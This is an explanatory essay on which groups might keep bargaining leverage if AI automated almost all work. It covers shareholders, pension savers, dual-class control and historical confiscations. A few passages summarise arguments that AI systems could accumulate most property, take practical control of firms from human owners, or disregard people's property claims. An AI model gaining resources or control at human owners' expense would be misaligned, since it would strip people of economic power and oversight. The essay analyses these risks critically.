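# Who Would Still Have Leverage if Machines Did Almost All Work

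## What leverage means when machines can do almost all work

Leverage is the power to win concessions because withdrawing one's work, property, consent or force would harm those in charge. A strike is a familiar example. Train drivers stop work, freight stops moving, and the railway raises their pay because the stoppage costs it more than the raise would. Conscripts, taxpayers and shoppers can press the powerful in similar ways. Most adults, though, get their main leverage from doing work that somebody else needs done.

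Since about 2025, writers on AI governance have asked what would happen to leverage under near-universal automation, when machines can do almost every job at least as well and as cheaply as people. The people who live by wages today would become a displaced majority, no longer needed for production. Some smaller groups might still control something that those in charge could not easily replace.

### Why states and firms have needed ordinary people

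*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives two US figures for the economic side of this need. About 60 per cent of national output goes to pay for labour, a share that has held roughly steady for over a century, and consumer spending equals about 70 per cent of output. Consumer spending depends heavily on pay for labour, since most consumers have money to spend only because they can do useful work.

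Governments have needed people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance pushed states towards more inclusive institutions. A state that wants skilled workers and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

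*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and the social contract, starts from the premise that powerful organisations look after people for two reasons. People bring in money, as taxes or profits, and they can threaten the organisations' hold on power, by voting or by revolt. One of the essays' examples is the laundry service and free meals at Silicon Valley firms, which paid for these perks because skilled engineers could leave for a competitor.

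Their older, military example comes from MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small chariot-riding elite could fight with bronze weapons, and that elite dominated. Once iron weapons armed a large part of the population, power spread and economic inequality fell. One ancient case is weak evidence on its own, but it illustrates the difference between needing people to fight and needing their work. A ruler may have either need without the other.

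### The argument that the need would end

Kulveit and colleagues begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well for two reasons. First, people deliberately influence them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Second, institutions cannot run without human labour and thought, so they must keep people alive, reasonably educated and willing to cooperate. This dependence is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

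On this account, AI differs from earlier machines because it could replace people in nearly every role at once, whereas people replaced by a loom or a calculator could move to other work. Competition would then push institutions to rely less on people. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose ground to one that did not, and a state that relied on human officials and soldiers would fear falling behind its rivals. As institutions came to need people less, people's deliberate efforts to influence them would also weaken. A union has little to threaten when the employer can bring in competent AI workers, and a boycott does little damage when the customers account for a shrinking share of total spending.

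Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, taxing the machines and sharing out the proceeds, shifts the burden onto the state just as the state is losing its reasons to listen to citizens. Citizens who live on public payments no longer fund the government, and the government gains leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss of power, in which people stay comfortable while their influence shrinks, from an absolute one, in which people struggle to obtain land, energy or food. They think the loss could become irreversible and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it.

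Drago and Laine tell a similar story but pay more attention to the people at the top. In their account, firms stop hiring junior staff, then lay them off, then replace more senior staff until only executives remain, if even they do. Revenue comes to depend on machines, much as it depends on oil in some resource-rich states, and the incentive to invest in people disappears. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, corporate taxes supplied only 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. A sharp rise in the share that comes from AI companies and other large firms would be one sign that the shift had begun.

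Drago and Laine also address the objection that some jobs will last because people want a human to do them. Most parents, for example, would prefer a human teacher. They answer that this preference does not matter if nobody has a reason to fund the school. Their reply is strong for any service that wages or public investment now pay for, but weaker for services that the rich buy for themselves, since their money does not depend on anyone else's job.

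Both arguments infer behaviour from incentives, which don't fully determine it. Drago and Laine concede that cultures and institutions have great inertia, and they reject the view that the outcome is inevitable. The more important gap here is that both arguments concern most people and don't cover the exceptions. *The Intelligence Curse* itself lists land, energy, computing and robots as things that would keep their value, which means that somebody would own them.

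### Measuring a threat

Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, frames the problem as one of leverage, which he describes as "the power to defend favourable arrangements". Whether a group has leverage depends on what those in charge would lose if it withdrew and the best machine substitute took its place, whether its members can act together, and whether those in charge can coerce them or buy them off.

Suppose a group of technicians provides a service worth 100 a year to a government, and machines could provide a version worth 90 at the same cost. If the technicians walk out, the government switches to the machines and loses 10, so their threat is worth 10 even though their service is worth 100.

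More generally, write V for the value of the service and C for its cost, with h for humans and m for the best machine:

threat = (V_h − C_h) − (V_m − C_m)

Suppose the technicians and the machines each cost 60 a year, and the government gains 40 a year from the technicians but would gain 30 from machines. The technicians could then push their pay up to 70 and no further. With no machine available, a walkout would cost the government the full 40. If the machine's cost falls to 45, it yields a gain of 45, more than the technicians' 40, so a walkout is no longer a threat even though people still do the job better. Workers keep this leverage only if the extra value of their better work exceeds what the government would save by using machines.

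Leverage also depends on how long replacement takes. If the machines take a year to install, the technicians can threaten a loss of 40 in that year but only 10 in each later year. A group may therefore look strong just before it is replaced, and a government that foresees a strike can weaken the threat by ordering the machines early.

The figure of 10 assumes all the technicians act together. One resignation among a thousand would barely hurt the government, and if half walk out and the loss is proportional, the threat is worth 5. Dispersed people who cannot talk freely or trust one another may have no real threat, even if they could do great harm by acting together. AI could make this worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state with advanced systems might predict unrest and stop it before it does damage.

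A group can win no more than the government would lose by getting round it, whether by force or by bribery. Suppose the government can compel the technicians to keep working, but would lose a total of 3 to policing and to sullen, slower work. It will then never concede more than 3. If it can instead keep the service going by paying a few key technicians an extra 2, the others can expect no more than 2.

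How much a loss matters to those in charge also depends on how much else they have. A government with revenue of 5,000 can ignore a loss of 10 that would be serious for a government with revenue of 50. For the same reason, Leicht doubts that jobs surviving in a shrinking part of a fast-growing economy would preserve much power for workers, even if they paid well.

### Income, rights and the power to defend them

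A pensioner may have a good income but no leverage. Her income arrives because a law or contract requires it, and if the payments stopped, she would have nothing to withdraw in return. By contrast, a badly paid power station operator may be able to cut off a city's electricity.

Leicht argues that recipients of public payments would not keep power as customers. If the state withheld the payments and left the money with the taxpayers who would have supplied it, total spending would be about the same. He makes a similar point about handing out rights to use computing power, which somebody can take away if the holders have no other leverage.

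People can also earn wages without having much leverage. Economists often point to comparative advantage: people may still find paid work when machines are better at everything, as long as machine time is scarce and better spent elsewhere. Leicht places such jobs between welfare and real indispensability, depending on how much it would cost to hand them to AI. By contrast, he calls work a genuine bottleneck if buyers will keep paying more for it because a person does it.

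Work gives people more than income and leverage. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that a fifth of workers would keep their job even if offered a guaranteed income of up to 120 per cent of their pay. Losing the purpose or company they get from work would be a real loss, but neither gives them leverage over anybody.

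Legal rights are a harder case. A vote is a claim on the government that does not depend on having a job, and it makes acting together easier because everyone votes on the same day under the same rules. But an election binds a government only while officials, judges and soldiers treat the result as binding, or while someone can impose serious consequences for ignoring it. Kulveit and colleagues expect that elections might continue to be held while deciding less and less. Whether they are right depends largely on who could still impose those consequences after automation.

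### How far automation had gone by late 2026

In late 2026, no economy was close to having machines do almost all work. US employers added 165,000 jobs in October and unemployment fell to 4.1 per cent, according to a New York Times report quoted in PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026).

AI was widely used but had not changed most workplaces much. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia at the start of the year. Some 69 per cent of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. On average, executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three. By August, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, still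 found adoption "widespread but shallow", with fewer than half of workers using generative AI in most occupations and tasks.

The effects were uneven. AI had reached about 75 per cent of computer programmers' tasks and about 67 per cent of data entry keyers' tasks, by a measure from the AI company Anthropic cited in IBTimes Australia's *What Jobs Will AI Replace the Most in 2027?*, whereas nurses, cooks and electricians were far less exposed. Employers blamed AI for 121,401 announced job cuts in the United States from January to October, about a fifth of the total, but for only 1,265 in October, according to the Challenger, Gray & Christmas count reported in IBTimes Australia's *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?*. Nobody verifies the reasons employers give. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, reports that Goldman Sachs considers the wave delayed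 and expects little hiring or firing for another year.

One explanation for the calm in the job market is that a job is a bundle of tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) recounts that AI did become good at reading scans, but radiologists are now in short supply because they also weigh patients' histories, judge urgency and sign reports. This is evidence against forecasts that an occupation will disappear because machines can do one of its tasks, but it doesn't show what happens once machines can do all of them.

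In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked respondents to imagine that by 2030 AI surpassed humans at most cognitive and physical tasks while matching them on cost and reliability. Even then, the typical forecast among economists was that the share of American adults in the labour force would fall from about 62 per cent to 55 per cent by 2050, with an 80 per cent range of 45.5 to 61 per cent. They attributed roughly half of the drop to AI. In the survey, which closed in February 2026, the economists on average put the chance of such rapid progress by 2030 at 14 per cent.

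In a separate poll of US economists for the Kent Clark Center's *AI, Jobs, and Education. What Next?*, almost two-thirds were uncertain whether AI would substantially raise unemployment within ten years, while 9 per cent agreed that it would and 25 per cent disagreed. Near-universal automation is thus an assumption that many economists doubt, and most of them would expect a majority of adults to be working even after very rapid progress.

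Economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey pointed to shortages of energy and chips and to sectors where human labour remains a bottleneck. The survey's instructions also mentioned regulation and social norms as possible constraints. Where one of these constraints holds, the people who control it may have leverage, even if machines do almost all work.

### Who might hold out

A holdout group is a set of people who might keep leverage after near-universal automation. Six are plausible candidates:

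- Shareholders, including people with pension savings, own firms whose machines would earn most of the income.
- Owners of land, energy supplies, data centres and chip plants may control a chokepoint, an input that production cannot do without and that few suppliers can provide.
- Some workers would keep customers who want a person, whatever a machine can do.
- Others do legally reserved work, which a law, licence or contract requires a person to do or approve.
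- Soldiers and police can refuse to use force, or use it themselves.
- Employees of the leading AI companies, the few firms that build the most capable general models, could withhold their skill or disclose what their employers are doing.

The same three tests apply to each group. Size is the number of people who hold the leverage themselves, not counting those who only depend on them. Durability is how long the leverage lasts before a better machine, a change in the law or a new supplier removes it. Willingness to ally is whether members would use their leverage to help the displaced majority, even at some loss to themselves.

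Being small can help a group organize but make it easier to buy off. Fifty chip engineers can easily agree to strike, but they are also cheap to bribe. Bribing the ten million members of a pension scheme is far harder, though most of them have never met and would struggle to act together.

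## People who own shares and pension savings

Shareholders don't live by wages, so automation threatens their income less than most people's. A share usually gives its holder a claim on part of a firm's profits and a vote on who runs it. Those profits could keep someone comfortable after paid work disappeared. But leverage depends more on control rights, the power to decide what an asset or firm does. Most savers have little say over the firms whose profits they receive.

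### Why income would move to owners

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners of machines, buildings, land and firms rather than to workers. In rich countries it has historically ranged from 20 to 40 per cent. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel ask how full automation would change it.

Trammell and Patel start from the French economist Thomas Piketty, who argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past, when workers and machines needed each other. A third hammer adds little for a worker with two hands, so as owners piled up capital, its return fell and wages rose. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to a small group that owns every oasis in a desert. Any one owner can get richer by digging another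 well, but if they all keep digging, water becomes so cheap that together they earn less than before. Robots that need no workers would not lose value this way.

Economists often write the relationship as a constant-elasticity production function:

Y = [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The weight a sets how much capital matters, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily firms swap workers for machines. If σ is 2, a 10 per cent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 20 per cent more machines per worker. If owners and workers each earn what their last unit adds to output, then:

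capital share = a·K^r / [a·K^r + (1 − a)·L^r]

Suppose a is 1/3 and capital (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, so the capital share starts at 33 per cent. Capital then grows tenfold while the number of workers stays the same. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and K^r is 0.1, so the share falls to 0.033/0.700, or about 5 per cent. If σ is 2, r is 0.5 and K^r is 3.16, so the share rises to 1.05/1.72, or about 61 per cent.

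| Elasticity (σ) | Capital share after tenfold growth | Owners' total income | Wage per worker | Output lost if every worker stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | falls by 80% | 2.0 times as high | all |
| 1 | 33% | 2.2 times as high | 2.2 times as high | all |
| 2 | 61% | 5.4 times as high | 1.7 times as high | 62% |
| infinite | 83% | 10 times as high | unchanged | 17% |

Workers can get richer while their share of income shrinks, as happens when σ is 2. The last column is a closer measure of leverage. At a capital share of 61 per cent, the economy would still lose most of its output if every worker went on strike. The threat becomes small only when machines can replace workers almost perfectly and there are very many of them.

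Past evidence suggests that the elasticity is low. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They add that inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarce input. Their case therefore depends on a forecast that AI will raise the elasticity above 1, and estimates from before AI can't show whether it will.

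### How high the capital share could climb

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) finds it plausible that AI will raise the share of income going to capital, perhaps to 70 or 80 per cent, but he disputes that it will reach 100 per cent. If workers still add something to production, capital's share can approach 100 per cent only if the stock of capital grows without limit. Savers will keep paying for new machines only while the return covers the machines' loss of value and compensates savers for waiting.

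Trammell and Patel report that AI chips lose about 30 per cent of their value each year, and Albrecht uses a similar figure. An older rule of thumb for capital in general is 5 to 10 per cent. If machines lose value as quickly as AI chips and savers also want 3 per cent a year for waiting, a new machine must earn 33 per cent a year, however many machines already exist. If the return ever drops below that level, the stock of machines stops growing and workers keep some share of income.

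This hurdle is probably lower than it looks. Chips lose value quickly because better ones arrive, but the same progress lets each dollar of new investment buy more computing. Albrecht himself notes that robots that cheaply build more robots would reduce the return savers need.

He also describes a shorter route to a capital share of 100 per cent, in which machines and workers are perfect substitutes and labour becomes worthless however much capital there is. Under the formula, though, perfect substitution (an infinite elasticity) leaves the wage unchanged, and the capital share approaches 100 per cent only as capital accumulates.

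Whether capital takes 80 or 100 per cent of income matters a great deal for leverage, because employers still need workers if a fifth of income goes to wages. Albrecht expects any fall in the wage share towards zero to pass through decades like that, in which shareholders would be gaining on workers without having replaced them.

### From unequal wealth to unequal income

Trammell and Patel measure the effect on inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. The US coefficient is 0.42 for income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mixture of assets, the income figure would rise to about 0.75.

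People hold different mixtures of assets, though. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a modest house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of a typical US home, about $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so the land under a cheap house is rarely worth much. They expect company shares to gain more from automation, and they put the Gini coefficient for share ownership above 0.9. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

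The gap could widen further because the rich tend to save a larger share of their income and have access to investments that pay more. In the past, extra capital lowered its own return, which slowed this process. Without that check, Trammell and Patel argue, nearly everything would eventually belong to people who started out rich, saved the most and took well-judged risks. They give an income Gini of 0.95 as an example of where inequality might settle even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

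The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that this follows from the premises but disputes the premises. The essay he is criticizing assumes that people will go on owning most capital, that they can manage it sensibly when machines are much smarter than they are, and that everyone will respect property claims however large they grow. Mowshowitz argues that AI systems will end up with most property if they are allowed to own it, since the best returns will go to AI systems that somebody has directed to seek them. He also argues that without property rights they will find it hard to trade, which is much of what would make them useful.

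Mowshowitz's point about AI ownership is speculative, since it depends on laws that no country has passed. The doubt about property is harder to dismiss, because a shareholder's position rests entirely on a legal claim that a government could cancel. He also questions whether inequality would matter if everyone were rich in absolute terms, but concedes that great wealth tends to turn into political power.

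Trammell and Patel propose a steep tax on capital that rises with wealth, coordinated worldwide so that owners cannot move their money to avoid it. Albrecht replies that workers would pay for it. If savers insist on earning 4 per cent after tax and the government takes half of all capital income, an investment must earn 8 per cent before tax. Firms drop projects that earn less, so workers have fewer machines to work with and wages fall. Coordination between countries doesn't prevent this, because savers can spend their money instead of investing it.

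Albrecht's argument is strongest while wages remain an important source of income. Once few people earn wages, lower wages matter less than what the tax pays for. Mowshowitz thinks a very small tax could support everyone in an economy that rich, but he adds that someone would still have to be able to collect it.

### Who owns shares now

In the United States, the poorer half of households held 1.1 per cent of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in the first quarter of 2026, according to Federal Reserve estimates (*Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*, 2026). Households between the middle and the richest tenth held 11.6 per cent, which leaves about 87 per cent for the richest tenth. The richest 1 per cent alone held 50.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's series for that group.

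| US households, by wealth | Share of company shares and mutual funds |
|---|---|
| Poorest 50% | 1.1% |
| Next 40% | 11.6% |
| Richest 10% | about 87% |
| Richest 1% (part of the richest 10%) | 50.2% |

The Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities And Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 0.1%* (2026) records $13.3 trillion in holdings. The top 0.1% is roughly 134,000 households, which hold an average of about $99 million each.

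Trammell and Patel calculated their Gini of 0.9 from 2023 figures in which the richest 1 per cent held 54 per cent, and they assumed equal holdings within each group. The same method gives about 0.87 with the Federal Reserve's newer figures, in which the top 1 per cent hold somewhat less. The true Gini is probably higher in both cases, because holdings within the top 1 per cent are also very unequal.

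Households between the midpoint and the top tenth held 21.2 per cent of shares and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2002, nearly twice the percentage they hold now. Part of the fall may come from savers moving money into workplace retirement accounts, which the Federal Reserve counts separately.

These numbers are estimates. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that statisticians combine national totals with a household survey held every three years, then project forward for later quarters. They last updated the series in June 2026, before the Federal Reserve (2026) published its 2025 survey results in October, so the figures for early 2026 still rely on the 2022 survey. A revision could move them by a point or two, but it is unlikely to show that the poorer half owns a significant share of stocks.

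Trammell and Patel report that 42 per cent of Americans held no stock in 2022, so a majority held some. Most of these shareholders own stock only through funds and retirement accounts. Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*, reports that 19 per cent of families owned stocks directly and that the typical family among them had $30,000 in shares.

Rising prices lifted shares to a record 33 per cent of household wealth by the end of 2025, when they were worth $67.77 trillion, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). The gains mostly went to people who already owned a lot. The richest 1 per cent controlled 31.7 per cent of all US wealth in late 2025, nearly as much as the bottom 90 per cent combined, according to Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026).

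Wealth also varies with age. The typical household headed by someone under 35 had a net worth of $33,000 in 2025, down 23 per cent in three years, while the typical household headed by someone 75 or over had $504,000, according to CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S*. At a return of 5 per cent, $33,000 yields $1,650 a year. Returns might be several times higher in an automated economy, but the younger household's income would still be low, and it would have lost the wages it meant to save from. Trammell and Patel argue more generally that the young catch up with the old by saving from wages, and that after automation they would depend on inheritance instead.

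### Pension savings

Pensions are more widely spread than shares. In a defined-benefit scheme, an employer or fund promises workers a fixed income in retirement. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 0.1 per cent of Americans hold 1.6 per cent of the value of those promises and the rest of the top 1 per cent hold 5.0 per cent, which makes about 6.6 per cent in total. In a defined-contribution scheme, each worker builds up an individual pot, and richer workers can put in more. Federal Reserve figures show that the top 1 per cent, excluding the richest 0.1 per cent, hold 10.6 per cent of the value of these pots.

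How much pension capital a country has depends on how it pays for old age. Pension funds and similar savings exceed a year's national output in the United States, the Netherlands, Denmark, Switzerland and Australia. In Germany and Italy they come to less than a fifth of national output, because the state pays most pensions from the contributions of current workers. A German pensioner therefore has a claim on younger people's wages rather than on machines, and automation would cut off that money unless the state found another source.

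Most people in poor countries have neither kind of pension. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, because poor countries have grown by combining underused workers with imported machinery. Without that advantage, incomes per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. Even very wide ownership within the United States or Denmark would leave out most of the people displaced worldwide.

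### What a shareholder can withhold

A shareholder who sells takes nothing out of the firm, unlike a worker who quits, because someone else now owns the shares and the machines keep running. Heavy selling can lower the share price, which worries managers who are paid in shares and makes it more expensive for the firm to raise money. A firm that expands out of its own profits can often ignore a lower share price.

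Owners have a stronger threat against governments, since they can put new investment in another country. Trammell and Patel describe an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and the investor puts all the earnings into the lower-tax country, that country holds twice as much of the capital as the other after around a decade. At a return of 100 per cent, this takes a year at most. Automation would also remove one reason to stay, because robot factories do not need skilled local workers. But executives, fund managers and very rich owners would hold this threat, because they decide where to build and typical savers do not.

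Within a firm, owners exert power mainly by voting for directors, who appoint and dismiss the chief executive. For most savers, somebody else casts the vote. If a nurse pays into a defined-benefit workplace pension, the scheme owns the shares and its trustees decide how to use them. If she pays into a defined-contribution scheme, she has her own pot, but it is usually invested in funds, which own the shares. In either case an asset manager often does the voting, under a general policy she has never read. A defined-benefit pension may be her safest income, but it may also give her the least control over the shares.

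Index funds have concentrated these votes. An index fund buys shares in every company on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large US companies, and charges very little because nobody has to choose which companies to buy. Its managers can't sell the fund's shares in a company they dislike while it stays on the list, so voting is their main way to influence it. The legal scholars Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated in 2019 that the three largest index managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at S&P 500 companies.

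Giving the votes back to savers would help only if they acted together. Suppose a saver has $100,000 in an index fund, and 5 per cent of the fund is in one company worth $4 trillion. Her stake is $5,000, about one part in 800 million. Since 2022 BlackRock has let some clients choose between voting policies. This makes joint action easier, because a policy that millions of people choose could swing a close vote. But few small investors vote even the shares they hold directly.

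The law also restricts what managers may do on savers' behalf. US law requires those who run private workplace pensions to act only in members' interest, for the purpose of paying their benefits. A manager who voted to keep a factory's staff at the expense of profit would risk breaking that duty, even if many members worked in factories. Pension savers are numerous, and automation would displace many of their relatives, so they might well want to help, but the institutions that hold their votes have a duty to raise their returns.

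### Companies that founders or trustees control

When dual-class companies first sell shares to the public, the founders keep shares with extra votes, often ten each, and the public buys shares with one vote or none. A founder who owns 15 per cent of the shares, all with ten votes, casts about 64 per cent of the votes if every other share has one. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 per cent of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook, with well under a fifth of its shares. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together control a little over half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Zuckerberg at Meta, and Page and Brin together at Alphabet, can therefore outvote all the other shareholders combined.

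Most savers also miss out on the income of private companies, whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Trammell and Patel calculate that private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent today. They attribute the rise largely to technology that outsiders struggle to value, since a firm cannot prove the worth of a secret process without revealing it. Large investors can pay experts to examine a firm before they buy, which small savers cannot afford to do. Trammell and Patel also expect firms to have less reason to list their shares in a very unequal world, because the public would have little money to invest.

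An index saver can still benefit indirectly, because listed companies own parts of private ones. Past inventions also suggest that savers don't need a stake in the inventor to benefit. Trammell and Patel note that most of the gains from railways went to people who moved goods by rail, rather than to the railways' owners or engineers. If AI follows that pattern, ordinary listed firms that use it well could earn more from it than the firms that build it.

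At the leading AI companies, though, control has been even more concentrated than ownership. When OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, restructured in October 2025, a non-profit foundation kept about 26 per cent of the business, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors had the remaining 47 per cent. The foundation also kept the right to appoint and remove every director of the business. Millions of people indirectly own a small part of OpenAI through Microsoft shares in their retirement funds, but this gives them no vote at OpenAI. If OpenAI sells new shares, the existing stakes shrink, but the foundation can keep its separate right to appoint directors.

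Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the power to elect a majority of its board to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Amazon and Google each invested billions of dollars without getting a board seat, and Google's stake of about 14 per cent in early 2025 carried no votes. Anthropic has said that a large enough majority of its shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

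## Whether owners can keep their property without other power

A nurse with savings in an index fund has almost no say over the companies it holds, and she may not mind as long as she gets her money. If machines did almost all work, though, that money would depend on courts, managers and officials who no longer needed her work. Some writers on AI think her legal claim would be enough to protect her savings. Others point to an earlier class that owned almost everything and still lost its position.

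### Landowners and factory owners

In a May 2024 essay, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that people who lived off machines they did not run would be in the position of aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution. In most societies, a small aristocracy then owned nearly all the capital, lived on rents and ran the government. Within 100 to 200 years, aristocrats were minor players at best, even in countries that had no political revolution. This happened even though factories and railways needed huge investments, which had seemed to put landowners in a good position to own the new economy too. Millidge gives five reasons why the machine owners would also lose ground.

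During industrialization, land earned a steady return, but factories earned more and could expand much faster, so industrialists who began with little overtook the landowners. After automation, the most valuable assets might be computing power or AI systems, and people who own much of today's capital may own little of either.

Nobody can own a slice of everything, so diversifying would not solve this problem. Most growth in a period of rapid change goes to new firms, and outsiders often cannot buy into them. Many early industrialists, for example, started with a small loan for one factory or mine and paid for the next out of profits. Index funds mostly hold the established firms that new firms overtake.

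Owners also cannot charge the full value of what they supply, because they don't know how much it is worth to the buyer. Suppose a field yields a farmer 100 a year beyond what he needs to live. The landlord knows this and can take nearly all of it in rent. A factory on the same field would earn 1,000, but the landlord doesn't know this, and his neighbours are offering similar fields for 100. The manufacturer pays about 100 and keeps about 900. Millidge expects AI systems that trade on their own account to build up capital from such differences between value and price.

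His fourth reason is that small losses compound. He reasons that if 1 per cent of value leaks to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners' share shrinks geometrically, and he thinks established owners today capture less than half of new value. The effect is slower if the leak applies only to gains. Suppose the original owners start with everything, total wealth doubles in each round, and they reinvest all their gains except a fraction λ, which goes to newcomers:

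share after n rounds = [(2 − λ)/2]^n

| Gains that leak to newcomers (λ) | Original owners' share after ten doublings | Their wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 974 times |
| 10% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |

A leak of 1 per cent would take a long time to matter much, so the argument needs a large one. Millidge accepts that the original owners become far richer even with a large leak. He expects people to live better while their control of the economy declines. Their leverage depends more on their share of the economy than on how well they live.

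Finally, managers know far more about a firm than its investors do, and they care more about it than an investor with money in hundreds of companies does. AI systems that ran firms would widen this gap. Millidge suggests that people could lose practical control well before they lost legal ownership.

### How well the comparison holds

In the discussion under the essay, one reader replied that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still very rich on average. Others answered that this counts only the survivors. Britain kept its peerage, but war, revolution and land reform ruined ruling families from France to China. In the eighteenth century, perhaps 3 or 4 million of Europe's 170 to 190 million people were nobles, and few of their descendants could live on land rents today. Nobody gave figures for the typical noble family, so the exchange doesn't settle how much private wealth survived.

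Evidence on whether industrial fortunes last is mixed. The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Societies, or MPIfG (2025), reports that August Oetker was already among the richest people in Germany in 1912, thanks to baking powder, and that his descendants are still on the country's rich list. The Deichmann family, by contrast, began with a shoemaker's shop in 1913 and became rich later. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, followed the heirs of earlier top billionaires and found that half were still among the 400 richest but none of the families was in the top ten. The Tokyo Stock Exchange delisted Yoshiaki Tsutsumi's Seibu Railway in 2004 after investigators found insider trading and false shareholder records. All these families could rely on working courts, so their experience helps predict peaceful decline but not seizure.

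Matthew Barnett, who later co-founded the automation company Mechanize, accepted nearly all of the essay's main points but objected to treating aristocrats as a class with one interest, since many of them gained from industry and some became industrialists. He also doubts that a peaceful loss of human power would be bad. His historical point is sound, but rentiers can take little reassurance from it. An aristocrat who opened a mine kept his position by helping to run the new economy, which people could not do if machines ran firms better.

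Another reader argued that the comparison would fail if AI systems were loyal. If an owner's machines reliably served her, someone with 30 per cent of the capital would also command 30 per cent of the best managers and workers, and would lose no value to disloyal ones. This is a strong reply for people who decide what the machines are trained to do, but someone who saves through index funds would not have that control.

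### Would the powerful respect old claims?

Barnett also argues that anyone who gains from predictable property rules has a reason to uphold them, even for people who are no longer useful. Governments don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. He expects AI systems to reason similarly, since newer systems would one day make them obsolete. The writer Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that confiscation would also leave the thieves with less to buy, because others would stop working and investing. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he proposes letting AI systems own property so that they come to depend on the same rules as people.

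The essay *On Owning Galaxies* objects that AI systems could respect one another's property but not people's. Human law has excluded groups in this way before. Slave owners had secure property while the people they enslaved had none, and under the English doctrine of coverture a wife's belongings largely passed to her husband. A young worker has reason to protect pensioners because he expects to become one, but much less reason to protect a group he can never join. Mowshowitz similarly writes that wealthy groups without other power have often lost their property while everyone else kept theirs.

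A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property could survive if AI systems follow their developers' written rules much as they do now and nobody has built them to redistribute wealth. Even then, Assadi's proposal would reduce one danger by increasing another, because Mowshowitz expects AI systems that are allowed to own property to end up with most of it.

### Seizure by a state

Governments have taken savings and firms when they wanted the money or the control and thought the owners could not stop them.

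Argentina's private pension funds held nearly $30 billion for about 9.5 million people in 2008. That October, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner proposed moving the accounts into the state system, and Congress approved the change within weeks. Savers lost their individual accounts and were promised a state pension instead. The government also acquired shares in dozens of companies. The private funds could vote no more than 5 per cent of any company's shares, but the government lifted this limit for itself in 2011, which gave it control rights the private funds never had.

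About 3 million people in Hungary belonged to private pension funds, with assets worth roughly a tenth of a year's national output. Under a law passed in late 2010, members who wanted to stay had to say so in person by the end of January 2011, and the government warned that those who stayed would stop earning state pension rights. About 97 per cent moved to the state system, and the government used much of their money to reduce its debt and cover spending.

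Yukos, then Russia's largest oil producer, belonged to a few very rich people. In October 2003 the authorities arrested its head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who was the country's richest man and had funded opposition parties. Tax officials then demanded more than $20 billion from the company. In December 2004 the state auctioned its main production unit for $9.35 billion to an unknown bidder, and the state oil company Rosneft bought that bidder within days. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006, and Khodorkovsky spent ten years in prison.

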